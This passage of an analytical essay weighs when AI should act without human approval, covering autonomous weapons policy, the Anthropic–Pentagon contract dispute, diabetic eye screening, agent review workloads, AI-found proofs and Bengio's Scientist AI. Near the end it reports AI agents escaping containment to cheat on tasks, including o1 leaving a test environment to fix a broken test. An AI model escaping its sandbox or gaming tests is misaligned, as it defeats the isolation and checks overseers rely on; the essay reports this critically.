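The newest evidence from Ukraine is mostly about the middle row. CSIS says that target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine there, but that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything alone. This seems to conflict with a later statement in the same paper that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". CSIS names Russia's V2U as the closest to full autonomy, and Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that the V2U can search for and select targets itself. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to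 activists, armed drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in conflict zones in a few cases, but not widely.

When a person marks the target, a drone's success rate measures how often it hits that target. This is weak evidence of how well a drone would perform if it chose the target itself, because it would also have to choose a lawful one, and hitting the wrong truck would be a failure however accurate the strike.

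### Could a machine show more restraint?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that removing people could make war more humane. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is clearly identified, even if the enemy destroys it. It doesn't panic or take revenge. It could also combine information from many sensors faster than a soldier can.

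Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About 10% admitted mistreating non-combatants or damaging their property unnecessarily. The survey is good evidence that troops fall short, but it doesn't measure how a machine would have behaved in their place. Arkin claims only that machines could eventually do better than people, and that they need not be perfect.

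His design includes an "ethical governor" that sits between the weapon and the part of the robot that proposes attacks. It blocks any attack that would break the laws of war or the mission's rules, and looks for the weapon and firing pattern that would do the least harm to civilians.

The governor can only block a shot, so an army could put it on a weapon that a soldier fires. In an invented example, soldiers and a machine each face 1,000 situations where firing would be unlawful and 1,000 where it would be lawful.

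| Who decides | Unlawful attacks | Lawful attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers alone | 50 | 950 |
| Machine alone | 20 | 900 |
| Soldiers, with a machine that can veto | 1 | 855 |

The last row assumes that the soldiers and the machine make unrelated mistakes. If the same things fool both of them, such as a camera that looks like a gun, there could be as many as 20 unlawful attacks. There couldn't be more, even if the soldiers tried to fire every time, because the machine would still block the other 980. For restraint alone, a machine that can only veto is therefore always at least as good as the same machine acting by itself.

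In this example, removing the human adds 45 lawful attacks, which can matter a great deal. Some of the attacks that the machine wrongly blocks may be a soldier's only defence. Troops would probably switch off a device that could stop them from shooting back, and they may have other weapons without one. A device that only gives warnings avoids that problem, but a furious soldier can ignore them. Like an autonomous machine, an operator who controls a ground robot from a bunker doesn't need to fire in self-defence, so Arkin's argument is a better case against putting frightened people in danger than against human decisions. Where jamming rules out remote control, the machine's lack of fear becomes a benefit of removing the human, provided the machine can tell a fighter from a civilian.

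The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that the user of an autonomous weapon often can't make the legally required judgments in advance. Its 2021 position on autonomous weapons notes that the user doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. The weapon acts when what its sensors detect matches a general profile. The laws of war require people to judge whether a particular person has surrendered, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The facts that decide this can change after launch. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey adds that nobody has a definition of a civilian precise enough to program.

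Better sensors and models could resolve part of this objection. They wouldn't resolve the ICRC's ethical objection that a machine process should not decide to kill a human being, and they wouldn't reproduce mercy that the law doesn't require. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recalls a girl of about five or six who scouted his team's position in Afghanistan for the Taliban. By his reading, the law allowed them to shoot her, but nobody on the team considered doing so. A governor that enforced only the law would not have stopped a machine from firing. Programmers could add a rule about children, but only for cases they had thought of.

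The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't predict, and to limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation. Phalanx could meet those conditions because it fires at missiles near a ship while a crew watches. A drone that holds its aim on a tank for 20 seconds comes close to meeting them. A drone that hunts for individual soldiers would violate the proposed ban on targeting people, however accurate it was.

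### What US policy requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Officials must get approval from a panel of senior leaders before developing most such weapons, and again before fielding them.

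The directive already treats the three military uses differently. Weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as missiles. A drone that pursues a target that a person has chosen counts as semi-autonomous and is also exempt. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive's original version, required designers to ensure that such a drone wouldn't choose new targets if it lost its link.

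Planning software is harder to classify. CSIS argues that the directive should cover any software that can select targets and direct weapons at them, because the lethal decision may soon be made in that software rather than in the drone. The argument is sound for software that sends orders straight to weapons. But with Maven as described here, a person still approves the list before a strike, and a wider definition wouldn't lengthen that review.

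Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The 2023 text added neither rule. "Appropriate" judgement may be a commander's decision about where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

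On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires military AI to be controllable, meaning people can monitor it and "take corrective action as needed". Supervised autonomy meets that standard, and so might a system that people can correct only after it has fired. The deadline was September 3, but as of early December the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a revision.

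The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to use these weapons. A memo of November 30 sets October 1, 2027 as the date for it to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the military from letting AI decide on a nuclear launch and from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, but it doesn't say what such judgement involves, NOTUS reports. The bill would also require the Pentagon to study whether AI is eroding soldiers' skills. Its passage is uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

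### The talks in Geneva

As with competing firms, only an agreement that binds every rival can remove the pressure on an army to field autonomous weapons. States have discussed such an agreement for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

Much of the disagreement is over whether to require human control as well as human judgement. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states want binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over autonomous weapons. The United States has long preferred to refer only to judgement. A commander can exercise judgement before launch by setting the rules, but control suggests that someone can still intervene afterwards, which may be impossible if a drone is jammed.

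Countries at the conference that ended on November 21, 2026 agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Decisions need consensus, so any country can block them, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text, ABC News reports.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

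A supplier can also set limits on military use. Anthropic let the US military use Claude for many national security purposes, but its contract terms ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, but it refused. In March he declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this account from the appeals court's opinion.

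Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare allowed a model to sort intelligence and suggest targets, as long as people really decided on the strikes. The ban would matter most for a drone that chooses its own targets, and perhaps for planning software if human approval became a formality. The Pentagon objected to a private company having any say over lawful military operations. Their dispute can't show whether such weapons work better without people, because either side could hold its position regardless of how well the weapons work.

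On September 25, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continuing to use Claude posed a security risk under procurement law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

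Under Trump's June memorandum, agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or prevent its use. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Nguyen and Horowitz, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, say this provision is widely seen as a response to Anthropic. If agencies enforce the memorandum, suppliers will have little power to insist that a person approve each strike, and that requirement will have to come from commanders, Congress or a treaty.

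## Cost, access and volume: when human time is the scarce input

Many decisions are too small to justify a person's time, or come up where no qualified person works. Suppose an online shop wants to translate a customer's comment about a kettle. A translator would charge $5 to check the AI's version, and a mistake would cost the shop about 10 cents in lost sales. The shop can afford to publish the translation only if nobody checks it, even though a translator would improve it. By contrast, an air force that can launch 1,000 strikes in a day can also supply officers to approve them.

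People often mistake this benefit for accuracy or speed. Under the rule for assigning cases, a human review is worth having only if it prevents more loss than it costs, and that cost depends on wages and the number of qualified people. Reviewing the same AI's work can therefore be worthwhile in a city hospital but not in a village 200 km from the nearest doctor.

An organisation can often use less of a person's time without removing the person. Radiologists in the MASAI trial did 44% less reading, although at least one still saw every scan. A person can also work remotely or check only some cases.

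### Eye exams in a diabetes clinic

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices anything wrong, so doctors recommend regular eye exams, but many patients never get them. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the ACCESS trial, which studied 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre in Baltimore. Staff referred about half of them to an eye doctor or optometrist, with a scripted talk and a leaflet on why the exam mattered. They photographed the others' eyes during the clinic visit, and an AI gave each patient a result within a minute, with no wait for a doctor.

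| | AI exam at the clinic | Referral elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an eye exam within six months | 100% | 22% |
| Followed through with an eye care visit | 64% of the 25 with abnormal results | 22% of everyone referred |

The trial changed both the reader of the photographs and the place of the exam. Patients in the AI group had the exam during a visit they were already making, which almost guaranteed a completion rate near 100%. The others had to book an appointment and travel to it. The follow-through figures also compare people in different situations. The 64% rate is for patients who had just learned that they might have eye disease, while the 22% rate is for patients who knew only that they were due for a check.

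In other studies, patients were also offered the exam on the spot, but people graded the photographs. In *Long-term Comparative Effectiveness of Telemedicine in Providing Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Examinations*, Mansberger, Sheppler and colleagues randomly assigned 567 adults either to have photographs taken at their usual clinic and graded remotely or to see an eye doctor. In the period around enrolment, 94.6% of the photograph group had an exam, compared with 43.9% of the other group. Over the following year, the gap narrowed to 53.0% against 33.2%. In Australia, *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening and Monitoring of Early Stage Disease* reports that five general practices working with remote ophthalmologists recorded exams for all their patients, compared with 22–53% in practices that carried on as usual. Most of the gain in completed exams in ACCESS therefore probably came from offering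 the exam on the spot, which doesn't require removing the human grader.

Remote grading often takes days, and a trial in Rwanda tested whether that delay affects referral attendance. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026), a review of six studies, describes the trial. An AI had flagged all 275 patients as needing a referral. Staff told half of them immediately and the rest three to five days later, after people had graded the photographs. Of those told immediately, 51.5% attended the referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited.

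The difference was barely statistically significant. The delay may not explain all of it, because patients who heard immediately got a colour-coded report at the clinic, while the others heard by text message and phone. But greater accuracy can't explain it, because the same AI had flagged everyone.

People can also give immediate results. In *Redesigning Clinical Pathways for Immediate Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Results* (Pedersen, Cuadros and colleagues, 2021), optometrists stood in for an AI by reading the photographs while patients were still in the office. Among patients advised to see a specialist within a month, attendance rose to 72% from a historical 35%. Staff also scheduled any needed follow-up appointments straight away, so immediate results may not explain the whole rise, and a comparison with past patients is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Still, the result suggests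 that fast human grading could match much of what the AI achieved in ACCESS.

The main obstacle is the cost of keeping a grader available. A clinic that photographs five patients a day needs about 15 minutes of grading but must keep a grader on call all day. If 30 such clinics shared two graders, each grader would be busy for just under four hours a day, and most patients would wait only a few minutes. None of these studies compares an AI with that arrangement. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes a trial designed for 2,364 people, but the trial compares immediate AI results with human grading that typically takes two to four weeks.

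### When removing specialists uses more of their time

Low-income countries have about 3.7 ophthalmologists per million people, compared with 76.2 in high-income countries, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In a country of 10 million people where 400,000 have diabetes, grading one set of photographs a year for each person with diabetes would take 20,000 hours at three minutes a set. That is the working time of about 12 specialists, or a third of the ophthalmologists in a typical low-income country of that size but less than 2% of those in a high-income one. Removing the grader is therefore worth far more where specialists are scarce, unless the country can train other people to grade.

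The AI doesn't treat anyone, however, and its false alarms take up specialists' time. A retina specialist who checked the photographs in ACCESS found that the AI had missed no disease but had correctly cleared only 78.9% of healthy patients. By these figures, about 15 of its 25 abnormal results were false alarms. If an eye exam takes a specialist 20 minutes and all 15 patients attend, their exams take 300 minutes. Checking the 25 flagged sets of photographs first would take only 75 minutes and could prevent most of those visits.

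Such a check can work well. Zhang and colleagues cite a screening programme in which specialists reviewed only the photographs that the AI flagged or couldn't grade. Together, the AI and the specialists caught 95.5% of cases and correctly cleared 98.2% of healthy patients.

But a slow check may lose patients. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (2023) compared AI alone, human grading, and a combination of the two in the San Francisco Bay Area. The AI alone gave results within 48 hours, while the other two could take a week. Leigh and colleagues report that 35.5% of patients attended the university's eye institute within 90 days of an abnormal AI result, compared with 12.0% after human grading. The rate for the combination was 11.7%, according to Ansari, Ansari and colleagues (2025) in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence*. The clinics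 used human grading before they introduced the AI, so other changes may explain some of the difference. If the delay explains the difference, the best design may be an AI that clears healthy patients alone and a specialist who checks the rest before they leave the clinic.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing AI that prescribes medicine without a doctor's decision. One company's AI can already renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. In a pilot that began on October 5, 2026, Nolla Health's AI issues new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how oversight loosens as the AI treats more patients.

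| Patients | What a physician does | Design |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Approval |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Full delegation with an audit |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Full delegation with a smaller audit |

Acne can usually wait until a physician has time to approve the prescription. If approval takes two minutes and a physician's time costs $180 an hour, removing the physician saves $6 and perhaps a few hours' wait. Replacing the visit probably saves much more, but that saving remains if a physician still approves the prescription. Renewals can be more urgent. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets on a Friday night may miss several doses before the doctor's office opens, although a pharmacist might be able to supply a few days' worth.

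The stages resemble Karnofsky's proposal to widen an AI's autonomy with experience. But treating more patients justifies wider autonomy only if physicians record how often they would have changed the prescription and the state is willing to stop the pilot if they would have changed too many.

If physicians find no serious errors in 500 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 in every 10,000 patients. A weekly sample is also slow to reveal a new problem. If physicians check 20 prescriptions a week, a fault that affects 1% of patients has only an 18% chance of appearing in any one week's sample, and an 87% chance of appearing over ten weeks. Such sampling may be acceptable for a cream that a patient can stop using, but it would be a poor safeguard for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

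### How many reviewers agents need

AI agents can make far more decisions in a day than a prescribing service. The number of people required to review them is

reviewers = (decisions per day × minutes per review) / minutes each reviewer has per day

Suppose a travel company's AI agents take 20,000 actions a day, such as changing bookings and answering complaints. An ordinary action takes three minutes to review, a consequential one takes six, and each reviewer has 400 minutes a day for reviews.

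| What people review | Reviews per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every action, at three minutes each | 20,000 | 150 |
| The 5% of actions that are consequential | 1,000 | 15 |
| A random 2% of all actions | 400 | 3 |
| Consequential actions and a random 2% of the rest | 1,380 | 18 |

Reviewing only consequential actions cuts the number of reviewers by 90%, even though each review takes twice as long. The company can require approval before an agent cancels a honeymoon, while letting agents correct a misspelt name without it. But this depends on the agents sorting actions correctly. If they label one consequential action in ten as ordinary, 100 consequential actions go ahead without approval every day.

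Random sampling takes even less human time but prevents very few errors. If 1% of the actions are wrong, the agents make 200 errors a day, and reviewers of a 2% sample see about four of them. The sample does help reviewers notice changes. If the error rate doubles, they will find about 56 errors in a week instead of 28, which is a good reason to stop the agents and look for the cause. The combined design lets the company approve actions where errors are expensive and estimate the error rate elsewhere.

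If the agents' output doubles and the company hires no more reviewers, the existing ones have to spend half as long on each action or leave more actions unchecked.

### Code written faster than people review it

Software companies have already run into this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Output meant the number of accepted pull requests, or proposed code changes, per engineer. The company reached the target in the tenth month, by which time AI was writing most of the changes.

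The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If a team went from 100 pull requests to 200, people would review 136 instead of 89, but 64 would go without human review instead of 11. A larger share of the human reviews were approvals without a comment. Automated reviewers soon covered more of the changes than people did.

Developers didn't have to undo or fix a larger share of changes afterwards. Perhaps the missing reviews would have caught little, or the automated reviewers caught the same mistakes. Or the harm may take longer to appear, for instance when somebody has to repair code that nobody at the company understands. Because He and colleagues observed a company rather than randomly removing reviewers, their results can't separate these explanations.

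*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar decline in the review of code from 224 organisations that develop AI. For people who run fleets of agents, the share of pull requests reviewed by someone other than the author fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The author may still have read a change that nobody else reviewed, but an author who runs dozens of agents has little time to read what each one writes.

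One person can supervise the writing of more code than they have time to read. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another in 11 days. The original was about 535,000 lines long, and reading it at 400 lines an hour would have taken 167 eight-hour days. A supervisor can't approve every line at that pace, but can run tests and investigate the failures. This method suits a rewrite because the new program can be checked against the old one, which isn't possible with an entirely new product.

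As users gain experience, they seem to shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent and interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Supervising this way saves users time but protects them only from mistakes they notice, and the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

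Other companies still need people to help with the work itself. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Dropping the final approval wouldn't free those people, because the agents couldn't finish the changes without them. By Amdahl's law, approval will take up a larger share of the remaining human time as agents improve.

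Even then, keeping a quick approval step may add little time. In a student project, *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* (Qasemzadeh, 2026), 160 people registered for exams on a mock website. Some did it by hand, some edited an AI's suggestion, and some could only accept or reject the AI's choice or ask for another. Most of the improvement in speed and errors came from having either form of AI help. This is weak evidence from one simple task, and every version left the user a decision, but it fits the view that agents save time mainly by doing the work.

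### RAND's two economies

If human time limits what AI can do, removing people could matter for the whole economy. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, models two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only helps people. In Agent World, AI can replace any worker and make more copies of itself. Output in each depends on capital *K*, technology *A* and labour:

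Tool World: output = K^0.35 × (A × people)^0.65

Agent World: output = K^0.35 × (A × (people + ω × agents))^0.65

Here ω is the number of human workers that one agent can replace, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10. The number of agents grows as spending on computers rises and computers become cheaper. A larger economy can therefore buy more agents, which make the economy larger still. Agents also improve technology by doing research. In Tool World, AI makes each researcher 10–90% more productive, but the number of researchers still depends on the human population.

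Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, using different assumptions each time. Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6), and by 2045 it was on average about 3.6 times as large.

That last figure exaggerates the typical result, because a few runs with explosive growth pull up the average. Tool World grew by about 2% a year, and an economy growing 2.6 points faster would be about 1.7 times as large after 20 years, not 3.6 times. In about 2% of the runs, Tool World came out ahead. The results also depend heavily on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support. Sytsma had no direct evidence for this number and used a range whose highest value is 1,000 times its lowest.

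A more basic problem is that the two worlds have different AI. Agent World has AI that can do any job at least as well as a person, while Tool World has only specialised systems. The difference in growth therefore reflects both better AI and letting it act alone. Sytsma also acknowledges that Agent World's lead is unsurprising, because the model by definition ties growth in Tool World to the human population.

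The model leaves out an economy in which people supervise capable agents. In its formula, with capital and technology held fixed, seven times as much labour produces about 3.5 times as much output. If every worker spent the day supervising seven agents, each as productive as a person, the economy would gain almost as much as the average gap between the two worlds. Each worker would have about 69 minutes a day to check each agent's work. That is too little time to approve every action, but it might be enough to approve the consequential ones and sample the rest. Growth would slow once everyone was supervising as many agents as they could, so full replacement might still produce more later.

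Agent World also assumes that its AI is safe and that the economy adapts without disruption. Sytsma calculates that Tool World would be the better choice if its safety and other benefits through 2045 were worth more than 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual output, depending on society's aversion to risk. If agents added a 5% chance of a catastrophe costing 50 years' output, the expected loss would be 2.5 years' output, enough to cancel the economic gain for all but the least cautious societies in Sytsma's calculation.

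## Whether an AI must act to become capable

In RAND's model, the AI that acts alone is also the more capable AI. Gwern thinks autonomy and capability go together, because a system that can choose what to look at, which experiments to run and how long to think should learn more than one trained on a fixed set of data. If so, keeping AI advisory takes up a person's time and also makes the advice worse.

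Suppose a chemist wants to know the melting point of a new material, which is between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Each test shows only whether a sample melted at one temperature.

| Choice of temperatures | Tests needed to find the melting point to within about 1 degree |
|---|---|
| Random | About 2,000 on average |
| Evenly spaced, planned in advance | About 1,000 |
| Always the middle of the remaining range | 10 |

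If the sample melts at 500 degrees, its melting point must be lower, so the next test is at 250. Each result halves the range. Narrowing the range to a fraction *ε* of its original width takes about 1/*ε* samples if the tests are evenly spaced, but about log₂(1/*ε*) if each test depends on the earlier ones. Gwern cites this kind of result from research on active learning, in which a program selects the examples it would learn the most from. The advantage is usually smaller in practice. For experiments that estimate several averages, Gwern mentions gains of 50% or more over splitting the samples evenly.

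Fixed data also leave out situations that experts avoid. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength and exposed it to positions missing from the records. By contrast, a data set of random robot arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so the robot has to try its best guess, see what happens and improve on it.

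### Acting in a search and acting in the world

A program can choose the next temperature to test without controlling the furnace, because a chemist can approve the choice and run the test. If choosing each test based on the previous result cuts the number of tests from 1,000 to ten, removing the chemist saves only ten approvals.

Gwern's argument is therefore about who chooses the next piece of information, not whether an AI's output takes effect without a person. Choosing the next calculation, playing a game against itself or running code on an isolated computer changes nothing outside the search. An organisation can leave an AI free to do these things and still require approval for actions that have outside effects, such as spending money, treating a patient or changing a live system.

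Most of Gwern's examples are of the first kind. They include networks that concentrate on the useful parts of an input, spend longer on hard problems, select their own training data or help to design other networks.

### Proofs found without supervision

Results from recent language models support Gwern's claim that acting during training makes a model more capable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised a model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 15.6% to 71%. The model's only actions were to write out its reasoning and give an answer, which a program checked. Companies have since used similar training to teach models to run code and search the web. The models learned by acting, but their answers did not have to take effect in the world.

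Freedom to act also helps an AI search for an answer. In August 2026 Anthropic described how a research version of Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. Jarred Sumner, the engineer behind the Bun rewrite, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and thousands of numerical checks.

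If a person had spent one minute approving each command, that would have taken 40 hours, longer than the search itself, so removing the human from those steps more than halved the time. Sumner, who isn't a mathematician, mostly sent encouragement. Other copies of Claude then looked for errors and proved the result again from scratch, and two of Anthropic's own mathematicians examined it.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 needed even less human involvement. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* on-off switches can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving three switches. It held that every algorithm for this problem needs at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. An internal Claude model found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n)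 Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with 14 million tokens of output and "no human input". OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis independently.

Nobody had to supervise the search, because people could check the result before using it. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one the paper announces. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a faulty two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the faulty version is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this quickly.

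Reading a statement can take far less time than reading its proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, which would take 32,500 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that, for the 3-SAT result, Anthropic kept the file containing the statement short "so that a reader can check this".

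People also want to understand a proof, and the human time this takes can again be the slowest step. Novaknown cites a report in *Science* that OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. Two days after the announcements, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recommended a simpler proof by Ryan O'Donnell in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A month later, Cook reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

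More such results have followed. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question, on the same day in November. These successes show that an AI can make major discoveries when people control only what happens to its output. They don't show that removing people from the search improved the results, since nobody ran the same models with a mathematician guiding them.

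### Where the separation weakens

Mathematics suits this arrangement because checking takes little effort and needs nothing from the outside world. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics with biomedicine, where each test is slow and costly and gives only a partial answer. An AI can't find out whether a drug works unless someone tests it on cells, animals or patients.

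Human approval also adds relatively little delay when tests are slow. If an experiment on cells takes two weeks, waiting a day for a scientist's approval adds about 7% to the total time. Under Zitnik's proposal, scientists still choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI continually reviews its hypotheses against the results.

Human approval is much harder when feedback comes quickly but only from real use. YouTube once replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. Gwern quotes the lead developer calling the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. Nobody could approve each recommendation, although the company could limit which videos the system might recommend and test it on a small share of users first. The developer also said that the system could "lead the users toward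 a different state", so it learned, at least in part, how to change people's behaviour.

Long tasks pose a different problem because a model trained only on experts' records has rarely seen the situations that follow a mistake, so one error can lead to more. For example, a model might have a 0.1% chance at each step of making its first mistake, then get every later step wrong.

| Length of task | Average wrong steps if it never recovers | Average wrong steps if it recovers at once |
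|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 steps | 4.9 | 0.1 |

When the task is ten times longer, the model that recovers from its mistakes makes ten times as many errors, and the one that doesn't makes about 90 times as many. A model can learn to recover through practice, but it needs somewhere to make mistakes. Engineers can give it a copy of a program to break, but they can't copy a hospital, and a simulation will leave out some of what happens in a real one.

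Dependent steps also make approval slower. If a reviewer takes an hour to respond, 100 unrelated requests can wait during the same hour. If each request depends on the result of the last, the waits add up to 100 hours. Asking for approval only at a few important points avoids most of that delay, but the reviewer then sees fewer mistakes as they happen.

Some outputs are also too complex for a person to check. According to Xena, the Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Reading them at 400 lines an hour would take 14 hours, and a person could read them all without confirming that each one is right. A plan for a company or a new medicine has no equivalent of Lean to check it, so a person may have to judge all of it.

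Finally, the search has to stay separate from the world. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that AI agents escaped their containment in 2026 to cheat on tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such behaviour comes from the training itself, because AIs trained to be more effective tend to become more driven and more like agents. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which escaped a test environment to fix a broken test. Such cases don't prove that every capable model will behave this way, but a company that relies on isolation has to secure it against the model as well as against outsiders.

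### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build a highly capable system that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, the ability to act and the pursuit of goals. The Scientist AI it proposes would be intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

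LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, for example, it might return 0.05. Its training data separate established facts from records of what somebody said, so that it learns to explain people's claims instead of imitating them. Its training also never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. Otherwise it could learn to make its predictions come true, as a footballer could by predicting that his team will lose and then playing badly.

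Bengio and colleagues say that such probabilities are enough to design experiments, without an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In the melting example, if the predictor gives a 50% chance that the sample melts at 500 degrees, 500 is the most informative temperature to test. A chemist or a few lines of code could pick it, and the search would still take only ten tests.

This answers Gwern's point about choosing experiments, but perhaps not his whole argument. Gwern expects a system that learns how to search to outperform one that follows rules written by people. Scientist AI also forgoes learning from the effects of its own outputs, which is how YouTube's system improved. The search still involves action. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), when the wider system has to look something up or use a tool, separate code that people can audit does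 so.

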